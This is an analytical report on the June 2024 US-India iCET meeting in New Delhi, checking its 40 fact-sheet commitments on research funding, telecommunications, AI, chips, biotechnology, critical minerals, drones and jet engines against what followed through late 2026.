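# The June 2024 iCET meeting in New Delhi and what came of its commitments

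## What was the June 2024 meeting, and what kind of document did it produce?

The national security advisers of the United States and India used the US-India initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) to steer cooperation on semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum computing, space and similar fields. Jake Sullivan, for the United States, and Ajit Doval, for India, chaired its second full meeting in New Delhi on 17 June 2024. The same day, the two governments issued a joint fact sheet with 40 entries, ranging from a radar satellite that was awaiting launch to research topics that officials hoped to take up. Diplomats call such entries deliverables, meaning results that a government says a meeting has produced or will produce. Because a deliverable can be anything from a signed contract to a vague hope, an assessment of what the meeting achieved has to start with how each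 entry is worded.

### How iCET worked

President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced iCET in Tokyo in May 2022, alongside a summit of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia). Sullivan and Doval launched it in Washington at the end of January 2023, with an informal discussion among officials, company heads and researchers one day and government talks the next. Their deputies reviewed progress in New Delhi in December 2023. Sullivan twice called off a trip for the annual review in early 2024 because of the war between Israel and Hamas, according to The Pioneer's *NSA Doval holds wide ranging talks with American counterpart Sullivan* (2024). Nearly seventeen months passed between the first iCET meeting and the second, during which the two sides widened the agenda to biotechnology, critical minerals, advanced materials and digital public infrastructure.

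Rudra Chaudhuri (2023), then director of the think tank Carnegie India, described iCET in *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?* as a framework with eight to ten streams of work, each with its own deals to strike, in which defence was only one part. He rejected two early readings of the initiative. Journalists had asked what the deal was, and some compared it unfavourably with the US-Indian nuclear agreement of 2008. Others took it for a new version of the Defense Technology and Trade Initiative (DTTI), a co-production effort that dated from 2012. The US National Security Council and its Indian counterpart, the National Security Council Secretariat, led iCET. They could convene people and press them for results, but ministries, agencies, universities and firms controlled the licences, grants and contracts. Most entries in the fact sheet therefore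 describe the work of those bodies.

Much of what India wanted from iCET depended on export controls, the rules that require a company to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States has two main systems. The State Department applies the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to military items, and the Commerce Department applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to commercial and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). Because the rules cover know-how, a US firm may need a licence just to send an Indian partner a technical drawing. Joint development, like sales, may therefore require a licence. Chaudhuri gave the example of commercial space, where Indian start-ups needed either timely licences or specific exemptions from ITAR.

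The United States worried instead that sensitive technology might pass from India to other countries. The White House fact sheet covers both concerns. Sullivan and Doval promised "concrete action in the coming months" on long-standing barriers to trade in strategic technology, and in the same paragraph resolved to stop leakage to "countries of concern". They named no regulation that either government would change. The closest to a specific pledge is the last of the 40 entries, where the Biden administration "continues to work" with Congress to lower barriers to exports of high-performance computing and source code.

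### The visit of 17 and 18 June

Sullivan was the first high-ranking US official to visit since Modi won a third term earlier that month, according to ABC News' *India and US vow to boost defense, trade ties*. Besides the session with Doval, Sullivan met Modi and the foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar. The two security advisers also discussed matters outside iCET, including a planned trade corridor from India through the Middle East to Europe, which fighting in the region had delayed.

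The delegation included Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell and Sethuraman Panchanathan, director of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research. According to the NSF, Panchanathan held separate talks with the Indian officials in charge of science, electronics, biotechnology and mines. Their departments would have to pay for or take part in much of what the fact sheet listed.

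On the Tuesday, Sullivan and Doval met chief executives from both countries at a roundtable hosted by the Confederation of Indian Industry. The National's *US and India hold talks on technology partnership in New Delhi* reported that Doval told the executives the two countries had to stay at the forefront of technology in case they needed to defend their value systems, and that Sullivan named innovation, production and deployment as the elements of a technology partnership. The fact sheet, issued on the Monday, already describes the roundtable in the past tense, so officials had evidently settled the text before the programme was over. That is normal for such documents, and it is a reason not to read the fact sheet as minutes of a discussion.

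The meeting also came at an awkward time. In 2023 US prosecutors had accused an Indian government official of directing a plot to kill Gurpatwant Singh Pannun, a Sikh separatist and American citizen, in New York. On the Friday before Sullivan's arrival, the Czech Republic extradited Nikhil Gupta, the Indian man whom prosecutors accused of trying to arrange the killing, to the United States. India denied involvement but had set up a committee to investigate the American allegations. The talks went ahead, and the fact sheet does not mention the case. This suggests that both governments valued the technology agenda enough to keep it separate from the dispute.

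### How to read the fact sheet

The 40 entries are grouped under eight headings: four on links between the two countries' research and start-up communities, seven on space, five on defence, six on telecommunications, four on biotechnology, three on semiconductors, seven on clean energy and critical minerals, and four on quantum technology, AI and high-performance computing. The number of entries under a heading is a poor indicator of how substantial they are. The three on semiconductors include a new partnership between named companies, while several of the seven on clean energy and critical minerals concern possible joint research.

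Each entry opens with a verb, which is the best clue to how far the work had progressed. "Celebrating the conclusion" introduces finished work, such as a framework for cooperation on human spaceflight. "Launching" marks a beginning, such as a partnership between the US Space Force and two Indian start-ups, 114ai and 3rdiTech. "Noting progress in negotiations" means the parties had not yet agreed, as with the manufacture of General Electric fighter engines in India. "Exploring opportunities" means nobody had committed to anything, as with India's possible role in a planned space station around the Moon.

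However, the verb alone does not always show whether an item was complete. "Noting" also introduces the "recent finalization" of a telecommunications roadmap, which was complete. "Welcoming" covers both India's observation of a US military space exercise in February 2024, which had already taken place, and "the discussions" on its planned purchase of American drones, which were still under way. In one entry, the governments were "celebrating" an announcement of prize winners that was still to come. The noun after the verb, such as a conclusion, launch, discussion or opportunity, usually shows how far an item had progressed.

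The document's tone is confident, but only five of its 40 entries specify an amount of money, and two give dates for future events: an investor summit in September 2024 and India's return to the space exercise in 2025. Many of the events listed had taken place months earlier, including a trade mission in February and a meeting of start-ups in March. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) was more positive, calling the readout of the meeting "impressive" and the fact sheet carefully worded, "peppered" with fellowships, joint defence challenges, new money for exchanges and "crucial agreements on space cooperation".

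The Indian and American versions are substantively identical. India's Ministry of External Affairs, in its *Joint Fact Sheet* (2024), put Doval before Sullivan, changed most instances of "U.S.-India" to "India-U.S." and added the honorifics "Shri" and "H.E." to the advisers' names. The sums, verbs and order of entries match, as do the misprints "healthy equity" for "health equity" and "field trails" for "field trials". In 2023, by contrast, the White House published a fact sheet on 31 January and the Indian ministry issued its own press release a day later. The single text of 2024 meant that both governments had accepted each verb, so where it has "noting progress", that was as much as they were prepared to say jointly.

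The fact sheet omits two statements of intent that American and Indian officials signed on 17 June. One was to set up a Gandhi-King Development Foundation, as the Central Chronicle reported two weeks later. The other bears directly on the largest sum of money in the fact sheet.

### The $90 million institute

The first entry is a US-India Global Challenges Institute, for which the two governments are "unlocking a combined $90+ million" over five years. The plan had begun with universities. In September 2023 the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents 71 leading research universities, and the council that governs the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) signed an agreement on it. As AAU described it, the institute would be a virtual network through which universities in the two countries could find partners in five fields: semiconductors, agriculture and food security,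 sustainable energy, health and pandemic preparedness, and emerging technologies.

The parties made a modest agreement to "promote and seek support for the design and establishment" of the institute, as quoted in AAU's *Task Force Report on Expanding U.S.-India Partnerships*, with a governing council to follow in 2024. Careers360's *India, US join hands to launch Global Challenges Institute, joint research centres* puts the initial commitment at $10 million or more. In February 2024 India's Department of Science and Technology brought the American and Indian universities together to advance the idea, and IIT Kanpur's account of the meeting still called the institute "proposed".

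Four months later, in June, the figure had grown ninefold and the verb was "unlocking". The next official text weakened much of that claim. PMIndia's *Joint Fact Sheet*, issued when Biden and Modi met in September 2024, states that the two governments "plan to mobilize up to $90+ million". The June figure was a minimum, while "up to" suggests that the September figure was a maximum, although the plus sign makes this unclear. The plan included "identifying options to implement" a statement of intent that officials had signed in New Delhi in June, so three months after announcing the "unlocking", the two governments were still looking for ways to carry out the statement behind it.

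There is little sign that they found any money. India's Department of Science & Technology, which had convened the February meeting, describes its joint work with the United States in its yearly reports. The American section of its *Annual Report 2024-25* covers research projects with the NSF and grants from a joint endowment fund, but doesn't mention the institute. The same section of the *Annual Report 2025-26* covers a materials programme, for which the department chose two of 56 proposals, and also omits the institute. These omissions don't prove that no money moved, since the IITs answer to a different ministry, but they are hard to reconcile with a five-year, $90 million programme in its second year. IIT Hyderabad's undated page, *Indo-US Initiative for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, describes the institute's role in the future tense.

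The political setting had also changed by then. In February 2025 Modi and President Donald Trump launched TRUST, the framework that replaced iCET, and announced a new research partnership between the NSF and India's Anusandhan National Research Foundation, according to BioSpectrum India's *US and India announce partnership to strengthen emerging technologies* (2025). The partnership gave the two governments another way to fund joint research without the institute.

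The next entry in the fact sheet had better results with far less money. It announced "nearly $5 million" for joint projects of the NSF and the Indian science department in telecommunications, autonomous vehicles and machine learning. By September 2024 the leaders had reported 11 awards, and the department's report for 2024-25 puts the number of selected projects at 13. In this case, the agencies had held a competition and chosen winners before the fact sheet was written.

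### The telecommunications entries

Five of the six telecommunications entries concern Open RAN or 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. A radio access network, or RAN, is the equipment that connects phones to an operator's core network. Operators have traditionally bought it as a package from one supplier. Open RAN sets common interfaces so that operators can combine parts from several suppliers, and it appealed to Washington as an alternative to Chinese equipment. In the remaining entry, the governments promise to cooperate on "secure and trusted" products without giving details. The wording on 6G is among the weakest in the document, saying only that working groups "would potentially focus on" certain technologies.

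One entry, unlike the rest, describes a specific award of $5 million from the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to the American companies Qualcomm and Mavenir to test their Open RAN system with the Indian operator Bharti Airtel, with a further $9.4 million from Qualcomm. HigherGov's *Project Grant 72038623FA00002*, a record in a database of US government awards, shows that the grant to Qualcomm began on 1 October 2023, more than eight months before the meeting. Its purpose was to prove the technology "in a large-scale, commercial deployment", with India as the testing ground and other Asian markets to follow.

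USAID later extended the end date by a year, to 30 September 2025, but the Trump administration dismantled the agency before then. In March 2025, when a list of terminations went to Congress, the administration planned to end 5,341 USAID programmes and keep 898 (Miolene, Jerving and Saldinger, 2025, *The USAID awards the Trump administration killed — and kept*). The Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, included the Open RAN grant on a list of "partial or complete" terminations.

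It is unclear how much work the cut prevented. HigherGov lists the full $5 million as obligated, which means the government had legally committed the money, though Qualcomm may not have received all of it. The database also marks the grant "complete", but this may mean only that the end date has passed, and the award was last changed on 21 January 2025, before the mass cancellations. The entry does not include Qualcomm's $9.4 million or any results from the trial with Airtel.

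USAID was also funding an 18-month, $410,000 project to train Open RAN technicians in India, which linked Indian institutions to an academy in the Philippines. In September 2024, Biden and Modi welcomed a larger plan for USAID to spend an initial $7 million expanding the academy worldwide, including in South Asia, but USAID closed in July 2025.

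## What did it promise on AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and critical minerals, and what followed?

The fact sheet has 18 entries under its headings for AI and computing, semiconductors, biotechnology, and clean energy and critical minerals, and none specifies a sum of money. Each entry is best judged by what the companies, research agencies and regulators behind it did afterwards. The fullest official update is a second White House fact sheet, from January 2025, when Sullivan made a final visit to New Delhi two weeks before Biden left office. It repeats many of the June items, often in the same words, and omits others. Officials had every reason to list their successes, though an omission doesn't prove that they had dropped an item.

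In the table, "done" means the promised event took place or the promised document exists. "Partly done" means work had begun but had not produced its intended result by the date shown. "Stalled" means the item stopped being mentioned publicly or missed its target date. "Untraceable" means the entry is too vague to check. The table also includes related items from elsewhere in the fact sheet and a chip plant that Biden and Modi announced three months later.

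| Commitment | Parties | Outcome | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research awards, including machine learning (nearly $5 million) | NSF and India's science department | Done | 2024–25 |
| Quantum and AI prize competition | US-India Science and Technology Endowment Fund | Done | September 2024 |
| Membership of a US-led computing institute | India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing | Done | June 2024 |
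| Easier exports of high-performance computing and source code | Biden administration and Congress | Stalled | January 2025 |
| AI software for military awareness | General Atomics and 114ai | Partly done | January 2025 |
| Space surveillance, data fusion and infrared sensors | US Space Force, 114ai and 3rdiTech | Partly done | January 2026 |
| Chip industry readiness assessment | US and Indian industry associations | Done | June 2024 |
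| Chips for guided munitions | General Atomics and 3rdiTech | Partly done | October 2024 |
| Military chip plant | Bharat Semi, 3rdiTech and US Space Force | Stalled | October 2026 |
| More contact with chip investors | None named | Untraceable | None |
| Bio-5 medicine supply consortium | US, India, South Korea, Japan and European Commission | Partly done | January 2025 |
| Framework for medicine supply chains | US and Indian health, science and foreign-policy bodies | Stalled | March 2026 |
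| Biotechnology funding call | NSF and India's Department of Biotechnology | Partly done | June 2024 |
| Bio-X biotechnology programme | US and Indian governments | Partly done | January 2025 |
| Critical minerals memorandum | US Commerce Department, Indian commerce and mines ministries | Done | October 2024 |
| Lithium and rare-earth investments | Minerals Security Partnership | Partly done | March 2026 |
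| Advanced materials forum | Universities, laboratories and companies | Done | November 2024 |
| Joint mineral exploration | US and Indian geological surveys | Partly done | January 2025 |

### AI and computing

Only one of the four entries under the heading for quantum technology, AI and high-performance computing mentions AI. It describes a competition, "Quantum Technologies and AI for Transforming Lives", which a joint endowment fund ran to support research with commercial potential. When Biden and Modi met in September 2024, they welcomed new awards from the fund in quantum technology and AI. The research awards that covered machine learning appear under another heading and also led to funded projects.

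Elsewhere AI comes up in passing, in connection with past events. An American trade mission had visited five Indian cities in February 2024 to build university links in AI and other fields, and American and Indian defence experts had discussed AI at the Pentagon in May. In the first quantum entry, the governments were "initiating new cooperation", including through a workshop at the University of California, Los Angeles, on encryption that could withstand future quantum computers, but the January 2025 fact sheet dates that workshop to September 2023.

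The start-up 114ai and General Atomics, the American maker of the MQ-9B drone, produced the military software, which the governments called an AI "multi-domain situational awareness" product. Software of this kind combines data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space so commanders can see events in one place. Officials listed its launch in June 2024 and again, in identical words, in January 2025. The second time, they still reported no buyer, trial or military user.

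None of the 40 entries in the White House text deals with AI safety or governance. Its introduction commits the two countries to technology that respects democratic values and human rights, but this applies to technology in general and assigns no work to anyone. This was a step back from June 2023, when Biden and Modi had promised to collaborate on trustworthy and responsible AI. The governments returned to the subject in January 2025 with half of one entry, on "promoting safe, secure, and trustworthy development of AI". The other half concerned AI for national security, and the entry named no institution, budget or test to put the safety part into practice.

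The last computing entry reports that India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), the state body that builds the country's supercomputers, had joined the Accelerated Data Analytics and Computing Institute, through which supercomputing centres in several countries exchange information. Membership gave C-DAC access to other centres' experience but no hardware. The entry also includes the US administration's promise to keep working with Congress on computing exports. Both items had appeared in the leaders' statement of June 2023. A year later, the United States had delivered the membership, which required no change to its export rules, but not the export changes.

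By January 2025 the White House list no longer included the pledge on computing exports. It instead included a framework, still under development, for investment in AI and for "aligning protections around the diffusion of AI technology". The following week the US Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to most of the world. The rule gave 18 close partners, not including India, largely free access and capped the computing power that other countries could import. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

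That decision spared India a new restriction but did not lower the older barriers that the 2024 pledge concerned. Trade may still grow under the existing rules. *Repairing the Breach* (Curtis, Martyn and Gupta, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, reports that the interim trade deal of February 2026 included an Indian statement of intent to buy $500 billion of American energy, metals and technology products over five years. That statement does not give any exporter a licence. The study puts demand from India's data centres at 5 to 17 gigawatts by 2030 and urges the two countries to build data centres and chip infrastructure together.

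### Semiconductors

The US Semiconductor Industry Association and its Indian counterpart completed the readiness assessment before the June meeting. It followed a decision at the first iCET meeting in January 2023 and was meant to identify near-term opportunities for companies. In September 2024 the State Department and India's electronics ministry announced a partnership under an American fund for secure chip supply chains. The State Department wanted a "comprehensive assessment" of India's chip industry before anyone could use the money, and it commissioned an international organisation to produce one.

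In *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024) objected to the second study. They asked why India needed two assessments and warned that another would only cause delay, though they acknowledged that the State Department followed the same practice in other countries. A government about to spend public money has some reason to want its own study instead of relying on one from industry associations. But iCET was supposed to shorten this kind of procedure, and here it did not.

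The other named partnership was between General Atomics and 3rdiTech, which works on image sensors. The governments said they were "launching" it to develop chips for precision-guided ammunition and other military electronics. But the leaders had already announced in their June 2023 statement, which Chaudhuri and Bhandari reproduce, that General Atomics would develop components with 3rdiTech and 114ai, with 3rdiTech working on semiconductors and 114ai on AI.

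The same 2023 statement reported that the US Space Force had signed its first international research and development agreement of this kind with the two start-ups. In June 2024 the governments nevertheless presented the partnership as new, though they gave it a more specific purpose: tracking objects in space, combining data from different sources, and making infrared sensors. The work with 3rdiTech seems to have continued. A 2026 publication from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the company as a partner of the Space Force and the US Air Force Research Laboratory in developing sensors for space imaging and defence.

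The most ambitious plan came in September 2024, when Biden and Modi announced Shakti, a chip fabrication plant, or fab, for national security. The partners were 3rdiTech, the US Space Force and Bharat Semi, which 3rdiTech's founders had set up in 2023. Vrinda Kapoor, who co-founded both companies, told Business Standard that they were "two sides of a coin". The plant was to make infrared, gallium nitride and silicon carbide chips. These are compound semiconductors, made from two or more elements, and some of them handle high power or detect infrared light better than ordinary silicon. Pacific Forum's *Shakti semiconductor plant a key first step US India cooperation* (2024) predicted that the plant would supply military hardware and critical telecommunications networks in both countries.

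A separate plant made practical sense because, as Chaudhuri and Bhandari explain, most commercial fabs avoid such materials for fear of contaminating their production lines, which leaves start-ups with few places to have their chips made. The timetable was optimistic, with construction due in 2025 according to Clarke's *Biden, Modi announce Indian wafer fab to supply US defence*. SP's Aviation gave the site as Jewar, in Uttar Pradesh. NDTV's *First India-US Semiconductor Fabrication Cooperation Of Its Kind A Reality* treated the plant almost as if it already existed.

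The plant still depended on American permission. In January 2025 the White House said the United States was "favorably reviewing" export licences and a technical assistance agreement, which allows an American party to share military know-how with a foreign one. This was encouraging, but the United States had not yet approved either. In October 2025, Pacific Forum's *PacNet 79* (2025) still described the plant as something the Space Force planned to develop.

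There is no sign that construction of Shakti has begun. The September 2024 announcement said that the India Semiconductor Mission, which subsidises chip plants for the government, would support the project. By July 2026 the Indian government had approved 12 chip projects, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*: one silicon fab, one silicon carbide fab, one gallium nitride plant for displays, and nine packaging units, which assemble and test finished chips. None matches the plan for Shakti. *Cabinet approves four semiconductor manufacturing units in Odisha, Punjab and Andhra Pradesh* reports that the silicon carbide fab belongs to SiCSem, which is building it in Odisha with a British partner. Neither Shakti nor Bharat Semi appears in the milestones that the Mission has published up to October 2026.

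That list of milestones is incomplete, and the governments might keep details of a military plant confidential. Still, leaders who had announced the project so publicly would probably have publicised its approval. Bharat Semi still exists. NITI Aayog's *Future of India Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a roadmap from the Indian government's policy think tank, lists Kapoor among its expert contributors as the company's chief executive. In July 2026 the cabinet also approved a second subsidy programme, worth 1.275 trillion rupees, and the mission has since invited applications for new fabs, so the plant could still get funding.

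Chaudhuri and Bhandari identify two difficulties that the Shakti plant would face even with a subsidy. First, American companies need a licence to export certain infrared detector arrays to India, and infrared chips were one of the plant's three products. Second, the plant would need enough demand. An earlier Pentagon scheme to buy chips from trusted American fabs failed partly because military orders never exceeded 2 per cent of any participating manufacturer's sales. Shakti's backers hoped to avoid this problem by also selling chips for 6G networks and high-speed trains, but they would have to win those customers from established suppliers.

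The remaining semiconductor commitment was to engage more with investors, but the fact sheet named none. India's chip industry grew after the meeting, and the American company Micron began commercial production at a packaging plant in Gujarat in February 2026. However, Micron had announced that investment a year before the fact sheet, and Chaudhuri and Bhandari accept that it was not a direct result of iCET. Subsidies are a more obvious explanation, since Micron agreed to pay up to $825 million of the plant's $2.75 billion cost and public incentives covered the rest.

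### Biotechnology

The biotechnology entries were mainly about medicines. India supplies more than 45 per cent of the generic medicines that Americans use, according to Curtis and colleagues, but both countries depend heavily on China for active pharmaceutical ingredients (the substances that give a medicine its effect) and the chemicals used to make them. A disruption in China could therefore cause shortages in the United States even if Indian factories kept running.

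Officials and companies from the United States, India, South Korea, Japan and the European Commission launched the Bio-5 consortium on 5 June 2024, twelve days before the iCET meeting, to reduce that risk. It was a "Track 1.5" body, which includes both government representatives and people from outside government, so it could coordinate plans but could not oblige a company to build a factory. To support it, the American and Indian governments were also developing a joint framework to reduce dependence on single suppliers. In January 2025 the White House cited Bio-5 as an example of successful cooperation but did not mention the framework.

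Fourteen months later, the 2024 framework had apparently made little difference. Curtis and colleagues recommend that the two countries set up a pharmaceutical resilience initiative to produce essential medicines and their ingredients in both countries, monitor supply risks and simplify regulation. The framework was supposed to provide something similar, and they would probably not have proposed the initiative if a working version had existed.

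The joint funding call was the first between the NSF and India's Department of Biotechnology. The governments did set it up, but they gave no budget or deadline, and its value depended on the projects the two agencies would fund. The January 2025 fact sheet lists no awards from it. In 2026 Curtis and colleagues were still calling for joint research funding to be a priority in biotechnology.

Bio-X, a vaguer commitment, was supposed to connect existing programmes in the two countries and make their biotechnology industries more competitive. The fact sheet gave two examples of what it might cover: molecular communication, in which cells or tiny devices signal to one another with chemicals, and the "Internet of Bio-Nano Things", a proposed network of such devices. In the January 2025 document, "welcoming the launch" had become "advancing", and both examples were gone. The entry had moved to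 a section on people and talent because the document had no heading for biotechnology.

### Critical minerals

The clearest success in this field was the critical minerals memorandum of understanding. In June 2024 the two governments committed to "quickly conclude" this agreement between the US Commerce Department and India's ministries of commerce and mines, and they signed it in October, less than four months later. It set out how the governments intended to cooperate, but did not by itself finance a mine or guarantee a buyer. It also did not settle what to do about graphite, gallium and germanium, on which officials were still "driving additional areas of cooperation" in January 2025.

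The projects with the largest potential gains were a lithium resource in South America and a rare-earth deposit in Africa. Lithium is used in batteries, and rare earths are used in the powerful magnets in electric motors and weapons. India was to invest in both projects through the Minerals Security Partnership, a US-led group that encourages mining and processing outside China. The entry did not name the countries, companies or sums, so it is hard to link any later investment to the promise.

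Neither project appears in the January 2025 fact sheet. Curtis and colleagues write that the two countries "have collaborated on projects to develop lithium and rare earths", but do not identify a site or an investor. In February 2026 Jaishankar attended a meeting on critical minerals in Washington, where the United States and its partners launched a new forum on supply chains. India was meanwhile investing $4 billion in its own critical minerals programme. That June, the Indian foreign ministry official K. Nagaraj Naidu told a roundtable that India and the United States were "now moving from principles to projects" in their cooperation on minerals, AI and other technologies, according to IANS's *India-Us deepen AI, chip partnership* (2026).

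The research commitments moved more slowly than the memorandum, except for the advanced materials forum, which brings together universities, national laboratories and companies and first met in November 2024. By January 2025, work on beneficiation, the process of separating valuable minerals from waste rock, had expanded, at least on paper, to include joint development of processing technology. The governments no longer listed possible cooperation on rare-earth magnets. The two countries' geological surveys were to explore and evaluate deposits of rare earths and other critical minerals together, but in January 2025 the governments were still "building a collaborative program" between the surveys, the same phrase they had used in June 2024.

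## What did it promise on defence and space, and what followed?

India's plans to buy American MQ-9B drones and to build General Electric (GE) fighter engines at home were the most expensive items in the fact sheet, although the governments put no price on either. By December 2026 India had signed a contract for the drones but not for the engines. The drone deal is mainly a purchase of finished aircraft. The engine deal depends on co-production, which means making a foreign design partly or wholly in the buyer's country. It also depends on technology transfer, in which the seller hands over the knowledge needed to make or modify a product. GE and India have spent more than three years negotiating how much of that knowledge India should get and what it should pay.

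### The MQ-9B drones

General Atomics' MQ-9B drone can fly for more than a day and carry missiles. On 15 June 2023, the week before Modi's state visit to Washington, India's Defence Acquisition Council, which approves major military purchases, agreed that the armed forces needed 31 of them, at an estimated cost of $3.07 billion. On 1 February 2024 the US government notified Congress of a possible sale worth $3.99 billion, including Hellfire missiles, guided bombs and ground control stations. Such a notification gives Congress a chance to block the sale, and the sum it lists is normally a maximum. Congress had let the sale proceed by the time Sullivan and Doval welcomed "the discussions" on the purchase in June 2024, but the two sides were still settling the price and terms.

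India signed the order for all 31 drones on 15 October 2024. The navy would get 15 and the army and air force eight each, for about $3.8 billion including weapons and support. General Atomics also agreed to set up a maintenance and repair depot in India. According to Indian press accounts, a little over 30 per cent of the components would be Indian, and deliveries were expected to run from January 2029 to September 2030. Indian companies would therefore get work on parts and repairs, but that falls far short of learning to design such an aircraft. In January 2025 the two governments welcomed India's acquisition of the drones, four years before the first was due.

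The Indian Navy has had to lease drones to fill the gap. In August 2026 India signed a $203 million contract to lease two Sea Guardians, the maritime version of the MQ-9B, for 30 months, according to Xinhua's *India inks 203-mln-USD lease deal for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (2026). The navy already flew two that it had leased a few years earlier, according to The Hitavada's *MoD inks pact with General Atomics* (2026). Thirty months from the signing would be February 2029, just after the first purchased drones are due. The lease costs more than $100 million per aircraft, not far below the average of roughly $120 million in the purchase contract. Waiting for the purchased drones is clearly expensive, though the comparison is rough because the two packages probably cover different equipment and services.

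### The F414 engine

GE Aerospace (2023) announced the engine plan on 22 June 2023, during Modi's visit. It had signed a memorandum of understanding with Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL), India's state-owned aircraft maker, that included the "potential joint production" of F414 engines for a new fighter, the Tejas Mk-2. The memorandum was not a production contract, and GE still needed export authorisation from the US government. The administration notified Congress of the plan that summer and Congress did not object. The Wire describes this as approval.

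American clearance allowed the companies to negotiate, but they still had to agree on which technologies GE would transfer. HAL hoped to finish negotiating by March 2025, according to Aviation Space India. In early February 2025, a HAL team was visiting GE's offices in Boston to find out which technologies were on offer, and Kadidal reported for the defence publisher Janes that the two sides had not yet agreed on them. They had therefore not settled this issue at the time of either the "progress in negotiations" of June 2024 or the "continued progress" of January 2025.

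In April 2026 the companies said they had "reached an agreement on technical matters". The Free Press Journal, citing Bloomberg, said the agreement resulted from nearly three years of negotiations. The companies then moved on to commercial terms, and Aviation Today expected a final contract later in the year.

Price soon became a serious obstacle. In June, *Tejas Mk1A hits fresh hurdle as one GE engine fails acceptance parameters* (Rana, 2026) reported that GE wanted about three times the earlier price for F414s to power prototypes of the Advanced Medium Combat Aircraft (AMCA), India's planned stealth fighter. In July, The Wire reported a similar increase in the co-production talks with HAL, from 700–800 million rupees per engine to well over 2 billion, and said GE wanted India to invest about $800 million in a production line. The Wire attributed its figures to unnamed industry officials.

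The threefold price increase is better established for the AMCA prototype engines than for co-production, because a high price for a small batch would not necessarily carry over to a long production run in India. According to The Wire, the prototypes need around 15 engines, while HAL's initial production of the Tejas Mk-2 needs 99. At 2 billion rupees each, 99 engines would cost about $2.1 billion, excluding the production line. HAL had started from a figure of roughly $1 billion at 2023 prices.

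GE has a strong bargaining position because India has designed its future fighters around the F414. The Wire's sources said that switching engines would require changes to the air intakes, fuel system and flight controls, followed by new tests and certification. The delay would be a serious problem for the air force, which has 29 fighter squadrons against an authorised strength of 42. *Rolls-Royce, Safran vie for India's next-generation fighter engine* (Pasricha, 2026) describes a competition between British and French companies to help India with a later engine, but neither company offers an immediate replacement for the F414. By early December 2026, GE and HAL had not announced a production contract.

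### How much is 80 per cent?

Accounts of the engine deal usually put the technology transfer at 80 per cent, but they differ on what this is a percentage of. Aviation Space India applies it to the value of the engine, while News Arena India (2026) cites officials who applied it to manufacturing technology and intellectual property. These measures differ because a company could make most of an engine's parts by value without knowing how to make the few that determine its performance. Cygnus (2026), in *Breaking the engine barrier*, advised caution because nobody had publicly confirmed the exact level of transfer.

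The missing 20 per cent probably includes the most valuable knowledge. According to The Wire, the technologies GE is unlikely to transfer include single-crystal turbine blades, heat-resistant coatings, the design of the combustor (where the fuel burns) and the cooling of the high-pressure turbine. Single-crystal blades have none of the internal boundaries at which ordinary metal weakens under heat and stress. Hotter engines can produce more thrust, so control of these technologies largely determines who can design a better engine. The Wire also reports that GE would keep the digital control system, which would limit HAL's ability to carry out major upgrades alone.

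The offer may still be unusually generous for the industry. GE Aerospace says it has US approval to share engine technology with other countries, such as South Korea, but calls the Indian agreement notable for its scope. Curtis and her colleagues go further, writing that the memorandum "will make India one of a handful of nations" able to produce jet engines. That claim is premature without a contract, and if The Wire is right about the exclusions, India could build this engine but would still struggle to develop the next one.

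### The other GE engine

HAL plans to make an initial 99 F414 engines under the co-production deal. India also ordered 99 engines from GE in 2021, which has caused some confusion, but that order was for complete F404s, a smaller engine that powers the Tejas Mk-1A. F404 deliveries are therefore not evidence of progress on the F414 deal.

| | F404-IN20 | F414-INS6 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Tejas Mk-1A | Tejas Mk-2 and first AMCA fighters |
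| Arrangement | Purchase from GE | Planned co-production by GE and HAL |
| Number | 99 ordered in 2021 and 113 in November 2025 | 99 planned initially |
| Price | $716 million, then about $1 billion | About $1 billion at 2023 prices, now in dispute |
| State in early December 2026 | Late deliveries under way | No announced production contract |

The first F404 engine reached HAL in March 2025, a year after HAL should have delivered the first Mk-1A aircraft, and one of the first six engines failed its acceptance inspection, Rana reported. HAL invoked a contract clause that entitles it to compensation from GE for late delivery. By September 2026 GE had supplied ten engines, but HAL had yet to hand over any Mk-1As, according to Rana. Supply then improved, and Hindustan Times' *GE Aerospace to deliver 5 more engines for LCA Mk-1A* (2026) reported on 1 December that five more engines were due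 by the end of the month, which would bring the year's total to 20.

On 13 April 2026, around the time of the technical agreement on the F414, GE Aerospace (2026) also announced a contract to help the Indian Air Force set up a repair depot for the F404. The depot should reduce India's dependence on repair centres abroad, but the contract is for maintenance and does not settle the terms of F414 production.

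### INDUS-X and land systems

The India-US Defense Acceleration Ecosystem (INDUS-X) was a much cheaper attempt to bring the two defence industries together. The governments launched it in June 2023 to connect start-ups, investors and universities, partly through competitions in which companies propose solutions to a military problem. The fact sheet lists up to $1.2 million in seed funding for ten American and Indian companies, or at most $120,000 each on average. That could pay for early development or a demonstration, but a company would need much more to put a product into military service.

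The investor summit was meant to help with this, and it took place as planned. White House officials reported in January 2025 that INDUS-X had held its third summit at Stanford the previous September. They also listed a new joint challenge on tracking objects in low Earth orbit and an upgraded agreement between the US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and its Indian counterpart. They did not report how much private money the summit had raised or whether either military had bought anything from the ten companies. Indian firms at Stanford complained about export licences and asked for shorter delays and clearer procedures, according to Chaudhuri and Bhandari.

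INDUS-X continued, at least formally, after the change of US president. In February 2025 Trump and Modi reaffirmed their commitment to it, welcomed plans for another summit that year, and announced INDUS Innovation, a programme on the same model for space, energy and other technologies. It is unclear whether the summit took place.

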